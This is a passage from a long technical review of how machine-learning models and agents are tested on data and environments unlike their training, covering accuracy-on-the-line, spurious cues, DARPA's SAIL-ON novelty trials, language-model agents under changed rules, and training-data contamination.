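Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts for about ten times as much as going from 50% to 51%. The fit was more precise than one would expect from theories like Ben-David's, though it was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for the tissue slides in WILDS.

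The ImageNet formula predicts that a model scoring 60% on the old test will score 46.4% on the new one, a drop of 13.6 points, and that a model scoring 80% will score 68.6%, a drop of 11.4 points. The stronger model loses less, but the formula predicts this from its higher score on the old test alone. Only a score well above the formula's prediction would suggest that a model's developers had found something that helps specifically with the shift.

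Nor does a small drop show that a system has adapted. Suppose the engineer tries three classifiers at the shelter, and that staff correct every answer:

| Classifier | Phone pictures | First 100 shelter pictures | Next 100 shelter pictures | Shelter average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 92% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Weak and fixed | 75% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Learns from corrections | 92% | 70% | 90% | 80% |

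The weak classifier has the smallest drop, 3 points, because its accuracy was lower to begin with. The classifier that learns has the largest drop, 12 points, even though it is the only one that adapts. The engineer can see its recovery only by scoring the early and late pictures separately, not from a single average.

The benchmarks described here report averages, and most of the systems they test stay fixed and get no corrections. A high score is therefore evidence of robustness rather than adaptation. Adaptive risk minimisation, one of DomainBed's fourteen methods, does adjust to batches of unlabelled test pictures. It averaged 66.1%, half a percentage point below plain training, but scored higher than plain training on Colored MNIST (56.2% to 51.5%).

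### Misleading cues that still work

On some domain generalization benchmarks, classifiers that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new domains. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern appears because the benchmarks don't penalise classifiers for relying on backgrounds and other accidental cues. If they are right, the pattern gives developers little reason to worry less about such classifiers.

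*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which relying on a misleading cue raises the training score but lowers the test score. Each item has a shape, which determines the answer, and a colour, which matches the answer 98% of the time in training but only 2% of the time in the test. A classifier trained in the ordinary way scored nearly 99% on the training data and 14% on the test, while one that could use only shape scored about 85% on both. But if colour still matched the answer 90% of the time in the test, a classifier that used only colour would score 90% and beat the one that used only shape, so the benchmark would reward the reliance on colour that it was supposed to detect.

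Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived the conditions under which a shift exposes such reliance, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of what such datasets could fail to expose. In one set of lung images, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube could miss patients who have not yet been treated. Testing the model on a second hospital's images would not reveal the problem if those patients had tubes too.

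One could reply that a cue which still works in a new hospital is not misleading there, and that the line may only show how rarely cues reverse in practice. This reply is somewhat persuasive if the average patient matters most, but it fails if the cue works for most patients and harms a recognisable group.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 networks on each dataset's training domains and recorded which test items each network got right. They then searched for a subset of test items, of a given size, on which the networks that were best on familiar data did worst. They checked the result on networks that had not been used in the search.

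| Test data | Items | Largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
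| Wild animals at another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test and −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. In the wildlife collection, the search tended to select images of bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, and to leave out those photographed in daylight at the centre of the frame.

Several checks suggest that these subsets are more than chance, although a search for bad subsets is bound to find some. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The items that most networks got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The pattern was weaker but still present when the networks used for the search and for the check had different designs. Label errors are harder to rule out. If a label is wrong, a better network may lose points for giving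 the true answer, which also produces a negative correlation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to turn the correlation negative. The absence of a line therefore does not prove that a benchmark tests for misleading cues.

### When special methods help

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that DomainBed's negative result depends on the kind of shift. It distinguishes simple cues that change a lot between domains, such as a digit's colour, from subtle shifts spread over many features, as in much of DomainBed. Its analysis favours special methods over plain training for the simple cues, but gives less reason to expect them to help with the subtle shifts. Even with coloured digits, the advantage shrank as the training set grew. With 500 examples, plain training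 scored 69% on the shifted test, IRM 72%, and a network trained without colour 82%. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 90%, 91% and 93%.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports much larger gains. Its method beat plain training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, where land and water backgrounds are the misleading cue, by 49.5 points on a collection of celebrity faces, and by 6.6 points on coloured digits. But the method trains on a few unlabelled pictures from the test domain, which DomainBed's rules forbid. Access to the new domain was not enough by itself, because most of the competing methods had the same pictures and still generalised poorly, some worse than plain training.

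Choosing between trained models can also require knowing the misleading cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested corrections for such cues on several datasets, including one of follicle images. With correct labels for the cue, the model with the best validation score also did best in the test, although models with similar validation scores could differ noticeably. With labels from an automatic cue-finding method, choosing a model by its validation score was about as good as choosing at random. A developer therefore often has to know what will change in the data before she can select a model that copes with the change.

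### New elements in familiar regions

A test can also look far from the training data when it isn't. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) set more than 700 tasks in which models predicted properties of crystals, mainly formation energy, the energy gained or lost when elements combine into a compound. For each task, they removed one kind of material from the training data, such as all materials containing magnesium or all those with a certain symmetry, and tested the models on those materials.

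Models often made accurate predictions for materials containing an element left out of training, even though they had learned nothing about how that element bonds with others. Predictions were scored with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. In a database of 146,000 materials, with one element left out at a time, a neural network scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks, and a much simpler method based on decision trees did so in 68%.

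To find out why, the researchers mapped the materials using the models' descriptions of them and measured how densely the training data covered the area around each test item. With magnesium left out of one database, 76% of the magnesium compounds lay in well-covered regions. In a test on structures with five or more elements, after training on simpler ones, 92% of the test structures were in well-covered regions. Other researchers had presented success on this test as an emergent ability of large models. But with oxygen left out, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside the well-covered regions, and for these $R^2$ was close to zero.

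As with the convex hull, whether an item lies outside the training data depends here on the choice of map, and the density of that data did not predict errors perfectly. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected the test pictures farthest from the training pictures, but this did not find the subsets where better networks did worse. Coverage seems to be a reasonable guide to the size of errors, but a misleading cue can cause failures on items that look close to the training data.

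The choice of description also explains much of the success with missing elements. Most of the models describe an atom by attributes such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, so a missing element falls between neighbours that were in the training data. Chemists worked out those attributes and the developers built them in, so in Chollet's terms they are priors, and a developer-aware measure would not credit the model with them. A language model that took text descriptions of the crystals as input treated each element's symbol as a token like any other. It did well on familiar data but was the worst model in most of the missing-element tasks.

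More training data did not make up for poor coverage. As the training set grew, errors fell for test materials in well-covered regions, but for those outside they fell little or rose. When Li, Rubungo and colleagues left hydrogen out of the training set and expanded it from about 10,000 to a million materials, the average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. The model trained on the small set made errors in both directions, centred on zero, while the one trained on the full set consistently overestimated the energy because the extra data had strengthened a bias that does not hold for hydrogen.

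## How is an agent tested on changes its designers did not foresee?

Most of the classifiers in these benchmarks could not learn during the test, and their developers could find out in advance what would change. From 2019 to 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). Its agents (programs that choose actions or make judgements one after another) had to adjust to a change while they worked, and their designers did not know what the change would be. *SAIL-ON*, DARPA's official web page for the programme, gives a military motive: AI could beat the best human players at chess and Go, but it coped badly with an adversary's surprise actions, changing weather or unfamiliar terrain.

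For SAIL-ON, DARPA selected ten teams to design agents and six to test them. Holder and colleagues point out that in earlier research the same people had often done both jobs, so the changes in their tests were not truly unexpected. SAIL-ON separated the two groups. The testing teams invented the changes and kept them secret, while the designers worked only with the ordinary version of each domain. For Monopoly, the testers used GNOME, a simulator that Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe in *Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* as separate from the development of the agents that play in it. Separating the groups is a practical substitute for subtracting the developers' knowledge from a system's score, as Chollet wanted to do, because it limits what the developers can know.

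The other domains included Angry Birds, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom, balancing a pole on a cart, and recognising images and human activities. DARPA required each agent to work in several of them. By the end of the programme, every agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains and a separate military one.

### Eight types of novelty

SAIL-ON's researchers sorted possible changes into a hierarchy, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess:

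| Type | What is new | Example from chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act by themselves | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Things that act by themselves | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Relations | Fixed relations between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece |
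| Environment | Conditions that do not depend on any particular thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Series of changes that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

A chess program that calculates its moves can handle a new opening without adapting, because the opening still follows the rules of chess. If the board gained extra columns, the same program might be unable to represent it. The hierarchy therefore describes what has changed, but not how far the change takes a particular agent outside its decision space.

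Two general theories of novelty appeared while the programme was running. In 2020, Pat Langley proposed describing novelties as transformations of an environment. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) lists four of his kinds: transformations of space and time, structure, processes, and constraints. In 2021, Terrance Boult and colleagues distinguished novelties in the world, in what an agent observes, and in the agent's own state. For example, a deteriorating camera produces novel observations of an unchanged world.

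*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines novelty relative to the agent, as something the agent has not experienced and cannot derive from what it knows. Flipping a room's layout is therefore novel to a robot that relies on a fixed map, but perhaps not to one that steers by distance sensors. A lamp's height may be new to a robot vacuum cleaner but make no difference to its work.

### What happens in a trial

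Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, set out the procedure:

1. The designers train their agent on the ordinary game. The testers choose a baseline agent, which plays the ordinary game well but has no means of adapting.
2. Both agents play a series of ordinary games. They do not know how long it will last.
3. The testers change the game without announcing it, and the change remains until the end of the trial.
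4. After every game, the testers record the result and the agent's estimate of the probability that something has changed.
5. The testers reset the agent to its initial state, so that it cannot carry anything over, and start another trial.

Designers can partly prepare, because only the content of the change is a surprise. Pinto and colleagues assume that the agents have been told there is only one change in each trial, so a designer can build an agent that waits for a single, sudden and permanent change.

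SAIL-ON uses three measures of detection: the share of trials with a correct detection, the average delay in those trials, and the share of trials with a false alarm. Suppose a trial has 100 games of Monopoly, and rents double from game 31. If the agent first reports a change after game 36, it has detected the change correctly but missed it in five games. If it reports a change after game 20, it has raised a false alarm, and the trial can't count as a correct detection, whatever the agent reports later.

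Accuracy would be a misleading measure of how well an agent detects novelty in Pinto and colleagues' Angry Birds experiment. Each trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 novel ones, so an agent that called every level novel would have been right at least 83% of the time.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes one way for an agent to detect a change. The agent first learns rules that predict what its actions will do, then stops learning. If several events in a row contradict its rules, it concludes that the world has changed and starts learning again. The designer chooses how many contradictions this takes. A lower number makes detection faster but would cause more false alarms in a game of chance.

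### Scoring the reaction

SAIL-ON measured how well agents coped with a change in two ways. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent after the change with the baseline before it, and performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the change:

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{baseline, before}}} \qquad\qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{agent, after}} + P_{\text{baseline, after}}}$$

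Here $P$ is performance on the task, such as the share of games won. If the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 30% after it, and the agent wins 60% after it, then NRP is 60/80 = 0.75 and PTI is 60/90, or about 0.67. An NRP of 1 means that the agent does as well in the changed game as the baseline did in the ordinary one. A PTI above 0.5 means that the agent copes better than the baseline. (Pereyda and Holder used the second ratio in their AIQ experiment.)

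A weak baseline inflates NRP. If the testers had chosen a baseline that won only 40% of ordinary games, the agent's NRP would be 1.5 with the same results. Its PTI would stay at 0.67 if the weak baseline still won 30% of games after the change, but would rise to 0.80 if the baseline won only 15%.

NRP also depends on whether the change makes the game harder for everyone. If no player could win more than 40% of the changed games, even a perfect agent would have an NRP of only 0.5. Pinto and colleagues found a case like this in Angry Birds. One agent scored roughly a seventh of what the baseline had scored on ordinary levels, but towards the end of the trial it was scoring nearly three times as much as the baseline on the same changed levels. Published NRP figures may not be comparable, because Pinto and colleagues add the agent's own performance to the denominator. With the 80% and 60% above,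 their formula gives 0.43 instead of 0.75.

Neither ratio includes the agent's own performance before the change. An overall average can also hide a recovery, as it did for the classifier that learned from corrections at the shelter, so SAIL-ON calculated separate scores for the first and last tenths of the changed games. Pinto and colleagues add a measure that divides late performance by the sum of early and late performance. An agent that wins 60% of its games throughout gets 0.5, and one that improves from 20% to 80% gets 0.8. An agent that adapts within the first game also gets 0.5, so that score doesn't show whether an agent adapted.

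### A Monopoly player

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that led on most measures in one of SAIL-ON's Monopoly evaluations. The agent looks only one move ahead, because a single roll of the dice can upset a longer plan. It scores each possible position by adding the value of its properties, its expected short- and long-term gains and losses in rent, and the benefit of completing a colour set.

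The agent adapts by updating the numbers that go into this sum. It keeps a record of rents, property positions, the odds of each dice roll and similar facts, and corrects the record when the game no longer matches it. If rents double, it records the new rents, which changes its valuations.

In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three copies of a simple baseline agent, so an equal share of wins would have been 25%. The testers used three types of change from an earlier scheme. Class novelties introduce new kinds of property or action, attribute novelties change values such as rents, and representation novelties change things like the order of properties on the board.

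| Change | Correctly detected | Best competitor | Games won | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
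| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The results fit the agent's design. It detected changed values most reliably, and it lost to a competitor only on the hard class novelties, where it did little better than an equal share. A new kind of property or action may have no entry in its record to update. The firewall kept the particular changes secret, but anyone who knows Monopoly can guess that a tester might alter the rents or the dice. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had built in ways to track both, so by Chollet's developer-aware standard, they deserve some of the credit for the agent's handling of those changes.

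A high win rate may also depend as much on the opponents as on the agent. The agent won 94% of games after medium attribute changes, far more than in ordinary Monopoly, possibly because those changes hurt the three baseline players, which could not adapt.

### The shape of a recovery

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent's recovery with four measures: its performance immediately after the change compared with random play (called resilience), its performance after one further attempt, the number of steps its performance takes to settle again, and the level at which it settles.

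Their example is a small grid with a locked door and two keys. They trained a standard reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error, for 500,000 steps, and then changed which key opened the door. The agent's resilience was only 0.0531. After one more attempt it earned a promising reward of 0.22, but it took about 300,000 further steps, more than half as many as its original training, to settle at 0.8, which was below its earlier level.

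Goel and colleagues tested agents on a longer task in *NovelGym*, a Minecraft-like world in which an agent has to gather materials and craft a pogo stick. They compared pure learners, which kept their old training and went on learning, with hybrids, which followed a plan and started learning only when an action failed. All of them succeeded every time before the changes. The table shows one agent of each type:

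| Change | Hybrid: drop in success | Hybrid: steps to adapt | Learner: drop in success | Learner: steps to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees can be cut only with an axe | 69 points | 68,160 | 100 points | 114,240 |
| Agent must trade from one square away | 50 points | 96,480 | 94 points | 350,880 |
| Fences surround the trees | 41 points | 66,400 | 100 points | 701,760 |
| Crafting table is on fire | 100 points | 252,000 | 100 points | 127,200 |

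Both types eventually succeeded in at least 92% of attempts. Goel and colleagues write that the hybrids adapted faster in every case, but in their own figures the learner recovered from the fire about twice as fast. The hybrid's advantage seems to depend on how much of its old plan still works. Even the hybrid's fastest recovery took more than 66,000 steps, and Goel and colleagues note that a real robot would rarely get that many.

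A fifth change made the task easier by adding a chest that contained everything needed for the pogo stick. The hybrid ignored the chest because its old plan still worked and no action failed. Goel and colleagues therefore did not count the chest as a novelty for the hybrid. That follows from the hybrid's design, but a test that measures only a drop in success and the recovery can't detect when an agent misses an opportunity like this.

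### Lessons from SAIL-ON

Holder and colleagues report that some agents without any means of adapting did well because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed. They conclude that agents can cope with such changes through a mixture of robustness and adaptation. As with the image benchmarks, then, a high score alone does not show that an agent adapted.

How well an agent adapted did not depend directly on how accurately it detected changes. The Monopoly agent detected only 32% of the hard representation changes and won 82% of its games after them, but it detected 48% of the hard class changes and won 29% of its games after those. Agents that could also describe a change did not adapt significantly better. Looking for changes takes time and effort that an agent could spend on the task, so designers have to balance the two. The balance differs between domains, because a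 game-playing agent can try something and see what happens, whereas an image classifier needs somebody to supply the correct labels.

The programme also found no way to fix a test's difficulty in advance. In the Monopoly evaluation, for example, the agent won more often after representation changes labelled "hard" than after those labelled "easy". *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) separates the complexity of the domain itself from the part that depends on the agent's goals, plans and skills. A tester who knows only the domain can assess the first part but not the second.

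Gamage and colleagues' experiment with Angry Birds shows how much the result depends on the agent. They gave 47 people and 11 programs puzzles with one novelty from each of the eight types. When the slingshot moved from the left side of the screen to the right, people solved 97% of the later puzzles and the programs solved none. With gravity inverted, people solved 92%, and the best program, which shot at random, solved 3%. Several programs relied on a supplied trajectory calculator that assumed the normal arrangement. The seven learning programs had been told when the novelty arrived, but this did not help them if they could not change how they aimed.

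People did better than the programs after some changes, but not after one that made some wooden objects magnetic. In that case, two adaptive programs solved 75% and 72% of the later puzzles, compared with 69% for people. But the programs had 40 changed puzzles in each trial, while people had four. People also had a lifetime's experience of falling and rolling objects, so the comparison doesn't show how well each would adapt from the same starting point.

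Holder and colleagues consider secrecy essential, but acknowledge that it makes results hard for peer reviewers to verify. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not tell their readers which class novelties had defeated their agent, because the testers had not told them. So an outsider can't check whether those changes were fair or what the agent did wrong. Publishing the changes would make such checks possible, but designers could then prepare for them.

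### Language-model agents

The agents in SAIL-ON were mostly built for games and other specific domains. As late as February 2026, *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026), a study of fixed strategies in games such as poker, called testing language models on changed rules "a vital next step". Such tests now exist, although they do not follow SAIL-ON's procedure exactly. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), from the same month, placed language-model agents in a world whose workings could change partway through. Some agents kept their early guesses about hidden rules or failed to adjust after a change.

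*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest counterpart to a SAIL-ON trial. An agent handles a series of cases in a field such as cybersecurity or healthcare, choosing one of four responses of increasing strength for each case. A hidden rule determines which response is best. The agent can invent cases to test its ideas, and it learns how well its choices worked. At some point the rule changes without announcement, so that one factor is replaced by another and a second factor starts to have the opposite effect.

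On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol scored 62, and the eight models averaged 37. When asked about the rule before and after the change, Gemini scored 64% on identifying what had changed, and GPT-6 Sol scored 48%. The change explains only part of the low scores, because when the rule stayed the same, scores were only about 6 points higher on average and GPT-6 Sol's was almost the same. The models' main difficulty was working out the first rule, so a low score on this test is only weak evidence of a failure to adapt.

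*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the change more directly. It tested agents that carry out computer tasks by typing commands. For each task, GPT-5.5 examined a successful attempt, found an unstated assumption behind it, and altered the computer so that the assumption no longer held. For example, if the attempt saved a file in a particular folder, GPT-5.5 might make that folder read-only. Singh and colleagues kept a change only if it made the original solution fail and GPT-5.5 could still complete the task at least once.

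Averaged over seven models, success fell from 84% on the ordinary tasks to 53% on the changed ones in one set, from 64% to 38% in another, and from 56% to 40% in a third. The drops are this large partly because the changes were selected for breaking a known solution. The differences between models are more informative. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the ordinary tasks (94.5% against 92.7%) but much worse on the changed ones (61.9% against 74.7%).

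Telling the agents exactly what had changed recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance on that set, so they could often do the changed task but had trouble finding out what was different. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the novelty in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to diagnose it in 79% and Grok in only 55%. In SAIL-ON, describing a novelty did little for adaptation because agents could often respond without a description, by updating a number or learning from rewards. An agent that types commands, however, has to work out why one failed before it can choose a better one.

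Language-model agents can also overlook changes that would help them, as the hybrid did with the chest. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents came across ready-made solutions in 79–81% of runs on one set of command-line tasks but used them in only 37–50%. On another benchmark, agents saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts and used it in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity, but some agents might have noticed the command and ignored it because they considered it cheating.

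None of these experiments fully reproduces SAIL-ON's firewall. The companies that built the models did not design the tests, which provides some separation, but in Singh and colleagues' experiment GPT-5.5 invented the changes, took the test and judged the agents' transcripts. Developers can also train for such tests once they know about them, which makes their models more useful but also prepares them for this kind of surprise. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model on tasks with changes of this kind, its success rate on new changed tasks rose to 29%, compared with 11% after the same amount of training on ordinary tasks.

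Even a secret change may be familiar to a model trained on the web. For example, making a folder read-only breaks an assumption that one successful attempt relied on, but people have been writing about that problem online for decades.

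## Can anyone tell what is new to a model trained on the web?

A tester who makes a folder read-only is guessing whether the model's training data included that problem. Outsiders usually can't check because developers rarely publish that data, and the developers themselves have far more text than anyone could read.

Developers also train models in stages, first on a huge collection of text, then on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on people's preferences between answers or on tasks with rewards. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that each stage has its own distribution, so an input can be familiar from one stage and new to another. A coding request in an odd format may resemble much of the text from the first stage but none of the instruction examples. A model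 that fails on it may know how to write the code and lack only practice with such requests.

The later stages of training make the reference distribution even harder to determine, because developers can create tasks for them. A model may have practised thousands of synthetic puzzles that never appeared on the web, so a web search would not find them.

### Copies, near copies and shared structure

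Suppose the engineer tests her classifier on a drawing of a dog. The contamination is exact if the training data included the same drawing, and near if the data included a cropped copy. It is structural if the data included thousands of drawings of other animals, because the test drawing shares their style but not their content. For a mathematics problem, the training data might likewise include the same text, a version with the names changed, or a different problem solved by the same method.

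Structural contamination matters if the engineer claims that a classifier trained on photographs handled drawings by itself, but not if she only wants to know whether her classifier can handle drawings.

Developers mostly look for strings of text that appear in both the test and the training data. OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and runs of 50 characters for GPT-4. Neither method catches a reworded problem. Testers can rule out copied solutions by setting problems that nobody has solved, but the training data may still contain the methods needed to solve them.

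### Removing the look-alikes

CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, did very well on sketches, while networks trained on ImageNet's photographs did poorly on them. But CLIP's training data came from the web, which is full of sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. LAION-400M contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in a standard test of sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP got about 35% of the sketches right when the collection contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate.

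To measure the effect of the look-alikes, the researchers deleted them and trained CLIP again from scratch. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then removed every web picture that resembled the sketch more closely. This took out 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to score about 14%. Look-alikes therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's success.

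The deletion removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left sketches of cats. The researchers acknowledged this and said that removing a whole domain would require deciding where it ends, for example whether a tattoo is a sketch. A year later, the same five researchers and two others tried to remove a whole domain in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings. With it, they found that one of the 2023 training sets still contained at least 11 million renditions, even though they had removed the look-alikes for six tests.

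They then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that the classifier was confident were photographs, and compared it with versions trained on equally large mixed sets:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random pictures from the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

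CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The proportion lost was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

The two studies are compatible. CLIP can handle a new sketch without having seen one much like it, but it does far worse if it has hardly seen any sketches. The 17.8% figure may overstate what it can do when trained on photographs alone. In a check on other web pictures, about 5% of those that the classifier accepted as photographs were something else. At that rate, nearly 3 million of the 57 million pictures would not be photographs.

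This method gives a causal answer because the training sets differ in a known way. But it requires access to the data and a new training run for every question. Each CLIP model took several days to train, and retraining a frontier language model would be far more expensive.

### Small models with known data

Researchers can also create all the training data themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their tasks used two operations on strings of letters. One, which we can call "rotate", replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The other, "shift", moves the first letter to the end.

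The models learned three of the four possible pairs (rotate twice, rotate then shift, and shift then rotate) and were tested on shifting twice. They solved 100% of new strings with the familiar pairs but only 0.01% with the new pair, where they wrote the intermediate step correctly and then gave the wrong answer. For example, shifting COLD twice gives OLDC and then LDCO. A model that applies the familiar "shift then rotate" instead would write OLDC and then answer BYQP.

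Models that had learned only one order of the two operations made the opposite error when asked for the other order. They used the order they had learned, so none of their intermediate steps were right, but all their answers were, because the order doesn't affect the result. Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" produced by patterns in the training data.

Some of their tests can't support this conclusion. When training included only rotation and the test required shifting, the models scored 0%, but the training data hadn't shown what shifting did, so a person would have failed too. The test of shifting twice is fairer, though three pairs of operations are little evidence that any operation can follow any other. The models quickly learned an unseen combination when just 15 examples of it were added per 100,000 training examples.

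Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reach a more favourable conclusion about new combinations. In their setting, a model learns single steps and never sees the whole task, like someone who learns to translate English into French and French into German, and then has to translate English into German. They prove that

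$$R_{\text{task}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the expected loss (a measure of error) on the final answer, $R_i$ is the expected loss on step $i$, $T$ is the number of steps, $k$ is the number of tokens the model writes per step, and $B$ is the largest possible loss on one token. A chain fails only if at least one step fails, so a model that gets each of ten steps wrong 1% of the time gets the whole chain wrong at most 10% of the time, even if it has never seen that chain.

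In their experiments, models trained with intermediate steps solved longer chains than any in training, while models trained without those steps did not. Keeping an explicit record of its progress was crucial for the model. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, found something similar in models with only about a million parameters, which worked on sequences of nested brackets. Written steps closed much of the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems, and the gain came from the content of the steps, not from the extra tokens.

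These results are consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues. The bound assumes that each step comes from the same distribution as in training, and it gains an extra term for every step that doesn't. The training data for the models that had to shift twice contained no steps taken in answer to that request, so even the individual steps were new to them.

It is less clear how far results from small models apply to large ones. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and similar trends when they fine-tuned existing models with 8 and 14 billion. But a frontier model differs from these in the variety of its training as well as in size, and that variety may be what teaches a model that operations can be combined freely. Experiments on small models can show whether a way of training produces generalisation under known conditions, but not what a particular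 large model has already seen.

*At the Edge of Understanding* looks inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the 25-million-parameter model trained on stories without typos, putting a typo in every word made nearly 30% more features active. A count like this could flag unfamiliar inputs to a large model without anyone seeing its training data. But it requires access to the model's internals, and the autoencoder has training data of its own. The one used for Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the model's activity during a collection of chats, so an input could be flagged because it differs from those chats, even if it was common in Llama's training data.

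### Changing a familiar task

A tester without access to a model's training data or internals can take a task the model does well and change a detail. In "Reasoning or Reciting?" (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked models to add numbers in base nine, among other tasks. The procedure is the same as in base ten except that one carries at nine, so 35 + 48 is 84 instead of 83. Models of the time did worse on such variants. GSM-Symbolic (2024) changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems or added irrelevant remarks, which also lowered scores. Another group wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems, to match the well-known GSM8K. Sharma and Chopra (2026) note in *EsoLang-Bench* that some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems.

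More recent models still lose accuracy when testers change the surface of a question. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, the researchers put typos into 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects:

| Model | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy with typos | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% | 41% |
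| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% | 55% |

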